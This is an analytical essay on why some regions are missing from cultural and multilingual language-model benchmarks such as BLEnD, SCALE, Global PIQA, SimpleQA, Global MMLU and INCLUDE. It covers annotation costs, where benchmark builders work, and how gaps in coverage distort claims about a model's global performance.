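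An estimate based on working time is more realistic. The times below are guesses, but the tasks are ones that the BLEnD teams describe:

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the questions | 2,500 responses, 1 minute each | 42 |
| Translating the questions | 500 questions, 3 minutes each | 25 |
| Merging and translating the answers | 500 lists, 5 minutes each | 42 |
| Checking multiple-choice questions | 300 questions, 2 minutes each | 10 |
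| Recruiting and supervising | One week's work | 40 |
| Total | | 159 |

At $10 an hour this comes to about $1,600, and at $30 an hour to about $4,800. Answering takes about a quarter of the time, so a panel of ten instead of five would be a fairly cheap improvement. People who know both English and the local language well do most of the work, and they may be harder to find than annotators.

Even if the true cost is three times these guesses, adding one more place would cost less than $15,000. That could easily be too much for a doctoral student, but it is very little for a large technology company. Yet companies also leave places out for lack of resources. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes SCALE, a collection of dishes, festivals, landmarks and other cultural items from 29 countries. Most of the team works at Google.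 Citing limited resources, they asked local people to contribute items in only nine of the countries and for only three of the seven subjects. The only sum in the paper is under $150, for testing two models.

Money is therefore a documented constraint on how much data teams collect, though hardly any teams publish their costs. It is a less convincing explanation for why the same regions are always missing. BLEnD's budget covered Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, and there is no obvious reason why collecting data in Uzbekistan or Cameroon would have cost more.

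### Who builds the benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also recorded where benchmark builders work. The 2,024 papers they studied cover all kinds of text benchmarks except English-only ones, and the builders come from 148 countries. But China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States account for at least 40% of the work. China's share grew from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024, and was the only one of the five to grow steadily. About 70% of the benchmarks come from academia.

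India is much poorer than the other four countries and Prolific doesn't accept people who live there, but it has many benchmarks and a large community of language researchers. That fits the idea that the number of local researchers matters more than wealth or access to a platform.

BLEnD and its extension provide more direct evidence. Every place in the original except North Korea had an author from there, and every language-culture pair added in the extension had a native-speaking academic as its lead. The extension paper lists authors from universities or research institutes in seven of the 15 new places (Australia, the Basque Country, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Sweden and Taiwan). The organisers may have chosen some places first and looked for a lead afterwards, so this doesn't prove that contacts determined the choice. But every new place needs a lead, so places where the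 organisers know nobody are likely to be left out.

Funding follows the same connections. BLEnD had support from a joint centre of the Korean university KAIST and the company NAVER, the South Korean government, Microsoft and a British research fellowship. The extension also had support from LG and from Spanish and European Union programmes. The Spanish and European money supported two researchers at the University of the Basque Country, and the extension added the Basque Country to the benchmark. A researcher in Port-au-Prince or Bishkek would need both a grant and an invitation to take part in such a project.

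Relying on academics to find annotators also affects the answers, because the people they know are probably more educated and more urban than the population as a whole. In Ethiopia and Assam, four of the five annotators had a master's degree.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap between languages widens because models do badly in low-resource languages, which leads researchers to turn to languages where they can show improvement more easily. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that researchers choose languages for this reason. One could also argue that poor performance attracts researchers, since a test that leading models fail is easier to publish than one they nearly all pass. A survey of researchers would help to settle the question.

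### What people don't write down

Myung and colleagues began by noting that people seldom document ordinary habits, such as what they keep in their backyards. Few encyclopaedias would mention this, because locals already know it.

For SCALE, Stepanyan and colleagues first extracted items from Wikidata and then had a language model add more. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of what they collected. Food and clothing, which change faster and vary more within a country, had far fewer entries. Wikidata also had the usual gaps for many non-Western countries, and most of its content was in English regardless of the country. Local contributors added about 200 items per subject that both cheaper methods had missed. It is unclear from the paper whether that figure is for each of the nine countries or for all nine together, which would be about 22 per subject for each country.

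Other benchmark builders also use material that is easy to get. About 40% of the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues reviewed draw on news, social media or Wikipedia. Journalists in Ghana will report on a new stadium, but they have little reason to report what spectators usually eat there.

The amount of text available, which affects how much a model can learn about a place, also varies greatly by language. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages of poorer countries have few pages even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. But the 2026 audit found ample web text linked to every large region, including those with hardly any benchmarks, so a lack of text can't by itself explain why so few benchmarks cover them.

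The shortage of written sources explains why cheap datasets cover landmarks such as castles more than everyday things such as breakfast. But BLEnD surveys local people and doesn't require any text about their country, so the shortage doesn't explain why it covers West Java and not Haiti.

### Global PIQA: credit instead of pay

*Global PIQA* (2025) used almost no hired annotators. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries wrote questions in their own languages in return for being named as authors. The organisers found them through online communities, social media, personal connections and grassroots groups that work on low-resource languages. They argue that researchers have the expertise and motivation to write good questions, while paid annotators have little incentive to do so.

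Each item has a situation or a question and two solutions, one of them wrong. Contributors wrote at least 100 items per language about everyday matters, preferably involving local foods, objects or customs. One group spent a month adapting sentences they heard from family and friends. Another checked that its items sounded natural by reading them aloud to parents and grandparents. The 146 groups produced 29,100 usable items, from which the organisers selected 100 for each of 136 language varieties. About 60% of the selected items are specific to a culture, and native speakers checked nearly all of them more than once.

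Contributors or their employers bore the cost of this unpaid work. If writing and checking an item took ten minutes, the 29,100 items took about 4,850 hours, worth roughly $50,000 to $150,000 at the wages assumed above. Offering co-authorship also attracts only people for whom a publication is useful, so a cook in Kinshasa, for example, would gain nothing from it. The organisers accept that the items are snapshots from the contributors and don't necessarily represent whole cultures.

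A separate set contains the same 103 questions in 131 language varieties. Two English speakers wrote the questions to avoid local customs, so they test how well a model reasons in a language rather than what it knows about a place. A model first translated the questions, and native speakers corrected the translations. They changed about 25 characters per question on average, but 274 for Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, which is nearly a complete rewrite. Languages with the least data can therefore require the most work from each volunteer, because models translate poorly into them.

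Some questions were hard to translate. Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west, so the organisers dropped two questions from that version. In at least 25 of the language varieties, the same verb means both "melt" and "dissolve", which ruined a question about sugar.

The project reached several African languages that BLEnD doesn't include. The table has the best score that any tested model achieved in six of them. Because guessing gets 25% on the shared questions and 50% on a language's own, the last two columns rescale the scores so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

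| Language | Country | Shared questions | Own questions | Shared, rescaled | Own, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau Malagasy | Madagascar | 95% | 76% | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Lingala | The two Congos | 92% | 72% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Urhobo | Nigeria | 66% | 89% | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Isoko | Nigeria | 60% | 96% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Idoma | Nigeria | 37% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ekpeye | Nigeria | 33% | 65% | 0.11 | 0.30 |

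According to *Global PIQA*, the results for Lingala and Malagasy indicate that models know the culture less well than the language. That may well be right, and rescaling makes the drop look larger. But the project warns that these questions vary a lot in difficulty, and the Lingala ones may have been unusually hard. Isoko's own questions were probably easier, since models can't plausibly know Isoko customs better than they can read Isoko. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, but the problem of uneven difficulty doesn't depend on the model.

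Lingala is still an important addition, because it is spoken in Middle Africa, one of the regions with the most missing benchmarks. The design suits places with their own language better than it suits the Caribbean and Central America, where most people speak Spanish or English, which they share with much larger countries. No one could tell from a list of languages that Cuba or Honduras was missing. The organisers allowed separate sets for regional varieties, such as Brazilian Portuguese, but these add only 12 to the 124 combinations of language and script.

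The project's organisers also write that more languages aren't always better, and that researchers should ask communities whether and how they want to be included. Some languages may therefore be absent because their speakers don't want to take part. How often this happens is unknown, so it is too early to count it among the main causes of missing data. The organisers also forbid developers to train AI systems on the data, though the ban protects the questions only if developers comply.

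### Central Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific islands

Like BLEnD and its extension, SCALE leaves out the Caribbean, the Pacific islands and the former Soviet republics of Central Asia. Extracting data on a thirtieth country from Wikidata would have cost almost nothing, so the limit may have come from later steps, for which the team needed local annotators and usually a translator.

Azerbaijan is a useful comparison for Central Asia because it is also a former Soviet republic, it isn't on Prolific's list, and its language counts as low-resource. BLEnD covers it because the team had an Azerbaijani author and recruited five young people, four of whom had no education beyond high school. The same approach would very likely work in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, and at least one benchmark team, CulturALL's, has already found a Kazakh volunteer.

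In the Caribbean, Jamaica and the Dominican Republic would need no new translation because the BLEnD questions already exist in English and Spanish. This should lower the cost by saving about 25 of the 159 hours in the estimate above. Haiti would need a translation into Haitian Creole.

The Pacific islands are probably the hardest of the three to collect data from. Papua New Guinea alone has hundreds of languages, and five people from Port Moresby could tell us little about life in the highlands. Small island states have few language researchers who could lead the work. A researcher in Australia or New Zealand could recruit emigrants from Samoa or Tonga on Prolific, much as BLEnD did for Iran, but the answers would come from people who no longer live there.

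### Questions drafted by language models

Builders could also ask a language model to write the questions, which costs almost nothing and can be done for any country. In *Global PIQA*, 16 of the 146 groups used a model for first drafts. Two groups reported keeping 14.6% and 22.0% of the drafts. The Tamil team found the drafts "consistently inadequate", and the Azerbaijani team discarded all of theirs.

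At those rates, a group has to read between 455 and 685 drafts to get 100 good items. If judging a draft takes a minute, that is about 8 to 11 hours, before any editing. Writing 100 items by hand at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. Reviewing drafts therefore saves some time, but not a lot, and it still requires a native speaker. Newer models presumably produce better drafts, which would save more time.

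Stepanyan and colleagues used a model on a larger scale, asking Gemini 1.5 Pro for 30 items that weren't already on the list for each country and subject. They repeated this ten times, giving up to 300 candidates for each combination. Checking them all would have been expensive, so they ranked the candidates by how common they were in web searches and had people check only the least common 30%. Three local annotators judged each of these, and the researchers kept it if at least one said yes.

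Requiring approval from only one of three annotators helps keep regional customs in the dataset. If 30% of people in a country would recognise a dish, the chance that at least one of the three annotators does is $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. If all three had to recognise it, the chance of keeping it would be under 3%. But the rule also lets mistakes through. If each annotator wrongly approves a false item 10% of the time, the chance that it is kept is $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%.

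The unchecked 70% are a bigger concern. The team assumed that rare items were the most likely to be wrong, which makes sense for things the model invented but less so for real things assigned to the wrong country. If a model lists a famous Turkish dish as Armenian, the dish will be common in web searches, so nobody will check it. Such errors are probably most frequent among neighbouring countries that receive little attention. GPT-4 made a similar mistake on BLEnD, where many of its wrong answers about Azerbaijan came from elsewhere in the Caucasus.

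A model also can't write questions about customs that are absent from its training data. If it drafts questions about Chad from the little material it was trained on, people in Chad can remove the false ones but won't necessarily notice what is missing. The remaining questions will cover only topics from that material, so models would score well on the test, and those scores would exaggerate how well they can answer questions about Chad.

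Models are more useful for supporting tasks. They can draft translations, suggest which answers mean the same thing, and produce extra wrong options, and a local person can correct this work quickly. In the time estimate above, translating the questions and merging the answers take 67 of the 159 hours. Halving those 67 hours would cut the total time for a new place by about a fifth, and people would still supply the questions and answers.

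## SimpleQA and Global MMLU: what missing regions do to global claims

Developers usually report one score per test rather than one per country, so readers seldom see which places a test leaves out. Knowing how many countries or languages a test covers doesn't solve this, as SimpleQA and Global MMLU show. Both tests are widely used, and people cite them as evidence of what a model knows, though neither is about everyday life.

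### The Colombian towns in SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid trainers wrote them for OpenAI. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. The trainer tried the question on four OpenAI models and could keep it only if at least one of them got it wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently, and the team dropped it if the two answers differed.

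*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited all of SimpleQA in September 2026 and found 362 questions about the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and much of Asia), or 8.4% of the total. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. A model could answer all 117 correctly without being able to answer any other question about Colombia, even though the count makes the country look like one of the best covered in the Global South.

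Without the Colombian questions, 234 remain, which is 5.4% of the full set. This overcorrects a little, because it also removes 11 Colombian questions on other subjects. If OpenAI had kept one founding-date question and dropped the other 116, the share would be 246 out of 4,210, or 5.8%. Even that may be too high, because there are smaller clusters too, such as eight questions about the codes of regional transport offices in India.

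Zahra and colleagues write that they traced all 117 questions to one contributor, but they don't describe how, and OpenAI didn't publish the writers' identities. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, counted 119 such questions and say only that near-identical questions often seem to come from the same person. That is the most likely explanation, though it is inferred rather than documented, because a trainer who has found a kind of question that models get wrong can produce another by changing the name of the town.

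The 117 questions in the cluster make up 2.7% of the test, so a model that had memorised the founding dates could score up to 2.7 points higher than an otherwise identical one. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview led GPT-4o by 4.5 points in 2024.

Haas and colleagues at Google reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed questions that shared a source page or closely resembled each other, balanced the topics and answer types, and discarded questions with conflicting sources. Developers still use this version, and *Thomson* (2026), a report on a recent language model, lists it among its tests. The cleaning addresses repetition, but it can't add questions about countries the trainers never wrote about.

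### Do the questions need English archives?

Zahra and colleagues also scored every question from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, with higher scores for a narrower cultural outlook. On the dimension that measures reliance on English-language archives, all 4,326 questions scored 1, which the rubric defines as "Primarily English; alternatives exist". They conclude that every question requires English-language archives, but only a score of 2 means that English archives alone can provide the answer.

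Their other evidence is that the questions are in English and that 99% of the listed web addresses lead to English sources. They classify 39.6% of the 15,401 addresses as English Wikipedia, 59.4% as other English sources and 1.0% as Wikipedia in other languages. These shares add up to 100%, so none of the addresses would lead to a site outside Wikipedia in Spanish, French or Chinese. It seems more likely that they counted every site outside Wikipedia as English.

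The addresses also show only where the trainers looked. Spanish sources surely record when Colombian towns were founded. The addresses suggest that the people who wrote and checked the questions relied mostly on English sources. This limits the test, because a subject that nobody has described in English had little chance of getting into it.

The scores are less reliable than the count of Colombian questions. A program assigned them, and they don't always match the rubric. For example, every SimpleQA question demands exactly one answer, which under the rubric should earn a 2 on another dimension, but 76% of the questions scored 0.

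Two people also scored a sample of 52 questions. Even after discussing their disagreements, they agreed less often than chance would predict on two of the six dimensions. Their agreement on English sources was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Alpha can't be calculated if every score is the same, so at least one of them must have given some question a score other than 1 on that dimension.

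Zahra and colleagues also wrote 50 comparison questions on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 points and the comparison set averaged 0.64. But every SimpleQA question got 1 point for relying on English sources, and every comparison question got 0. Without that dimension, the averages would be 0.78 and 0.64, so nearly all of the difference comes from the score that is in doubt.

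### An English exam in 42 languages

MMLU is a set of about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from anatomy to American history. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extended it to 42 languages, including English, and measured how much of it depends on knowledge of particular places.

For Global MMLU, 200 annotators labeled 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people looked at each question and decided whether answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A label counted if at least half of them chose it. A question with any of the three labels was "culturally sensitive", and 792 questions (28%) were.

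Among the questions with a single region label, 64.5% required knowledge of North America and 20.4% required knowledge of Europe, for a total of 84.9%. But only about two-thirds of the sensitive questions had a geographic label, so questions about North America or Europe make up roughly 450 of the 2,850, or 16%. Most MMLU questions, such as those on mathematics and anatomy, aren't about any place. When a question does depend on a culture, it is usually American culture. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and about three-quarters of those questions required knowledge of the United States.

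The share for the full test could differ from 28% by several points, because the sample gives every subject equal weight. In the full test, some subjects have about 100 questions and professional law has more than 1,500. The share also varies by subject. All of the sampled questions in Moral Scenarios had one of the labels, partly because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

The number of languages in a benchmark doesn't show which countries it covers. Global MMLU's Kyrgyz version has the same questions about American history as the English one. Global MMLU also includes Nyanja, which Malawians call Chichewa, although the 2026 audit of 277 benchmarks found no region-specific benchmark for Chichewa in Malawi. The test has no questions from residents of Kyrgyzstan or Malawi, so including their languages doesn't mean that it covers those countries. Its parallel questions are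 useful for comparing how well a model works in different languages.

Even that comparison depends on the translations. Cohere's page for *Global MMLU* calls it a "human-verified benchmark covering 42 languages", but according to Singh and colleagues, 16 of those languages have only machine translations. By elimination, these include Kyrgyz, Nyanja, Hausa, Igbo, Malagasy, Shona and Somali. Another 11 count as community-translated because they have at least 50 human-translated questions. "Human-verified" fits the smaller Global MMLU Lite much better, because people translated or corrected all of its questions.

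Machine translation can also make models look better than they are. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-translated questions than on the same questions translated by people. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models learned low-resource languages largely from machine-translated text. If so, the scores for the 16 languages may overstate how well models handle text written by people in those languages.

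### Why the rankings changed

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models, all now out of date. In each language they ranked the models on all 2,850 questions, and then again on the 792 sensitive questions and on the other 2,058. These are the average changes per language, compared with the ranking on all the questions:

| Questions | Models that changed rank | Places moved in total |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,058 others | 3.4 | 3.7 |
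| The 792 sensitive ones | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Most changes in rank were small. If the third and fourth models swap places, that counts as two changes of rank and two places moved. Singh and colleagues take the larger changes on the culturally sensitive questions as evidence that cultural content affects the rankings.

Culturally sensitive questions probably do change the rankings, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The 2,058 other questions are 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The sensitive group is also smaller, so chance affects its results more. For a score of 60%, the margin of error is about 3.4 points with 792 questions and 2.1 points with 2,058.

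The two groups also differ in subject. The humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the others, while science, technology and mathematics make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the others. A model that is good at history and bad at chemistry would do better on the sensitive questions even if culture made no difference. On average, the models scored higher on the sensitive questions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the mix of subjects.

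Global MMLU Lite avoids some of these problems because it has 200 questions of each kind per language. The models did worse on its culturally sensitive questions, and Singh and colleagues report that rankings still changed more on them, particularly in low-resource languages. This is better evidence that cultural content matters. Ranking the models on random groups of 792 questions would show how much of the original change in rankings was due to chance.

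Most of the sensitive questions are about the United States, so a high score on them mainly reflects knowledge of that country. It is weak evidence of how well a model can answer questions about Malawi or Kyrgyzstan.

### INCLUDE: exams written in each country

In *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) avoided translation by collecting exams that people had written for their own countries. They gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 1,926 exams in 52 countries. The exams include school and university tests, professional qualifications in fields such as medicine and law, and driving licence tests. About 40% of the questions came from existing datasets. Native speakers checked the rest against the original documents.

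A Greek driving test covers Greek traffic law, which a translated American exam would not. But exams cover what schools and licensing bodies want people to know, which isn't the same as what people know from daily life. Romanou and colleagues classify 16.4% of the questions as cultural and 34.4% as independent of region. The rest are about local rules, or about subjects like business that may vary by region.

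These labels are rough because the team labeled whole exams rather than individual questions. In an exam for Greek doctors, a question about bones would get the same label as one about Greek prescribing rules.

The scores can't be used to rank countries either. The Persian exams may be harder than the Italian ones, and Romanou and colleagues accept that local exams can't correspond exactly across languages. They also report scores by language, so a single Arabic score can't show whether a model knows less about Morocco than about Egypt.

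Comparisons within one language are more informative because language can't explain the difference, as with the two Koreas in BLEnD. GPT-4o did better on exams in general history than on exams in the region's own history in every language that had both, except Telugu. The regional exams might be harder, but it would be odd for that to be true in almost every language.

INCLUDE also shows that a limit on answer length can make a model seem to know less about a region than it does. When Romanou and colleagues raised GPT-4o's limit from 50 to 512 tokens (pieces of words), its score rose by 3.1 points on average, but by 17.2 points in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian. In those two languages, the model had been explaining its reasoning first and reaching the shorter limit before it gave an answer.

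### One model, several averages

BLEnD and its extension have both parallel questions and local answers, so their scores for individual places are easier to compare. An average over those places is another matter. GPT-4.1's local-language short-answer scores on the new data in the BLEnD extension, published by Ousidhoum and colleagues, give quite different averages depending on what one counts:

| What the average includes | GPT-4.1's average |
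|---|---|
| All 18 language-culture pairs | 61.7% |
| 15 places, with Singapore counted once | 58.6% |
| 13 places, without Morocco and Sri Lanka | 62.3% |

Singapore has four of the 18 pairs, and they average 77%, so counting them separately makes the overall average 3 points higher than counting Singapore once. Both methods are valid, since one weights every pair equally and the other weights every place equally. But a reader who sees only "61.7% across 18 language-culture pairs" won't know that Singapore accounts for over a fifth of the pairs.

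The third row leaves out Morocco (31.2%) and Sri Lanka (38.6%), which have the two lowest scores. If the organisers had failed to find annotators in those two countries, they would have published an average nearly 4 points higher for the same model.

Adding places has similar effects. Adding Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria, from the 2024 data, would lower the average for the 15 places to 55.7%, while adding the United States and the United Kingdom would raise it to 61.0%. The choice of two places accounts for this entire gap of about 5 points, which would attract attention if it separated two models.

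### How far off a world average could be

One can work out how much the missing places could matter without assuming anything about them. Let $w$ be the share of the world's people who live in covered places, and let $m$ be the model's average score there, weighted by population. Scores can't be below 0 or above 100, so the world average must satisfy

$$wm \;\le\; \text{world average} \;\le\; wm + 100(1-w)$$

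The lower bound assumes that the model gets everything wrong in the missing places, and the upper bound assumes that it gets everything right.

The 15 new places have about 620 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, so $w$ is about 0.075. Weighted by population, GPT-4.1's average there is about 63%, because Egypt, Japan and the Philippines count for more than Ireland or the Basque Country. The world average could then be anywhere from 4.7% to 97.2%.

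The distance between the bounds is $100(1-w)$, so it depends only on how many people the covered places have:

| Places counted as covered | People | $w$ | Distance between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 new places | 0.62 billion | 0.075 | 92.5 points |
| All 31 places in BLEnD and its extension | 3.5 billion | 0.42 | 58 points |
| The same, if Assam stands for all of India | 4.9 billion | 0.59 | 41 points |

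These population figures are rounded, with about 130 million people for Northern Nigeria. They are also generous, because they count all Sri Lankans as covered by a few Tamil speakers and all of China's 1.4 billion people as covered by one set of answers. Such decisions greatly affect the coverage. In the last row, letting five people from Assam represent India adds 17 percentage points, even though the answers are the same.

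A model is unlikely to score 0% or 100% in every missing place, so assuming less extreme scores would give narrower, more realistic bounds. If the model scored between 30% and 80% in every missing place, which is close to the range in the new data, its world average would be between 32% and 79%. That range is still too wide to be of much use.

The 63% figure may be too high as an estimate for the whole world, because the reasons a place is missing may also be reasons for a low score. Places with local language researchers are more likely to be covered, and they probably also have more digital text for models to learn from. If the organisers had picked places at random, it would be reasonable to assume that the missing places resemble the covered ones.

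The few scores from south of the Sahara are also low. GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% on Ethiopia in Amharic and 32.4% on Northern Nigeria in Hausa, far below its average on the new places. If the rest of the region is similar, more than a billion people live in places where 63% would greatly overstate the model's score. Scoring problems and short answer lists may explain part of these low scores, but the same problems would affect many of the missing places too.

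Adding some of the missing countries wouldn't lower the average. GPT-4.1 would probably do well on Germany, Canada and Norway, which aren't in BLEnD or its extension. The world average could therefore be higher or lower than the published one, but it's more likely to be lower, because the missing population in Africa and South Asia is large.

### Claims that survive missing places

Claims that compare two countries in the data don't require global coverage, as long as the comparison is fair. For example, GPT-4.1 does worse on Morocco than on Egypt, and results from Chad or Haiti couldn't change that.

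Some global claims hold despite missing places. Among the 15 new places, GPT-4.1 has its highest local-language score for France, at 78.6%, and its lowest for Morocco, at 31.2%. The gap between its best and worst places on this test is therefore at least 47 points, since adding places could widen the gap but not narrow it.

Claims about the world as a whole are different:

| Claim | Does it survive missing places? |
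|---|---|
| The model does worse on Morocco than on Egypt | Yes |
| The gap between its best and worst places is at least 47 points | Yes |
| It averages 58.6% on these 15 places | Yes, if the places are listed |
| Model A does better than model B on these places | Yes |
| Model A knows the world's cultures better than model B | No |
| The model would average about 60% worldwide | No |
| The model represents world cultures | No |

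The comparison between models A and B is the easiest to overstate. Suppose that A leads B by $d$ points on average in the covered places. In the worst case, B leads by 100 points everywhere else. A is certain to lead worldwide only if $wd > 100(1-w)$, which means

$$w > \frac{100}{100+d}$$

If a model leads by 10 points in the covered places, those places would need to hold about 91% of the world's people to guarantee that it also leads worldwide. In practice, a model that does better in 31 varied places will probably do better in most others too, but that is a judgement about how models behave, and the benchmark can't confirm it.

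Covering every country would not be enough to support the last claim in the table, because a model could do well on every country's questions and still overlook minorities or assume an English-speaking setting when nobody names the country.

Benchmark authors tend to be careful about the scope of their claims in their limitations sections. Ousidhoum and colleagues write, "We do not claim that our benchmark is fully representative". Singh and colleagues call their 42 languages "only a tiny fraction of the world's linguistic diversity". Wei and colleagues say that SimpleQA measures factual accuracy only for short questions with a single verifiable answer. In their introduction, Romanou and colleagues say that INCLUDE makes it possible to evaluate "how state-of-the-art models serve diverse language users around the world", which is a broad claim for a benchmark of exam questions in 44 languages.

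Ousidhoum and colleagues limited culture to national borders and a few set topics to make annotation feasible. They defend the resulting partial coverage as "a useful starting point" and invite others to add regions and more annotators. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores on culturally sensitive questions separately, so that a single total doesn't hide how they differ from scores on other questions.

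The defence is a good one, because without the extension nobody would know that GPT-4.1 does so badly on Morocco, and that is useful to Moroccans whether or not Chad has any data. The problem arises when someone averages the scores and drops the list of places. "GPT-4.1 averaged 58.6% on these 15 places, with Morocco lowest at 31.2%" is a line longer than "58.6% across world cultures", but it will still be true when someone adds a sixteenth place.
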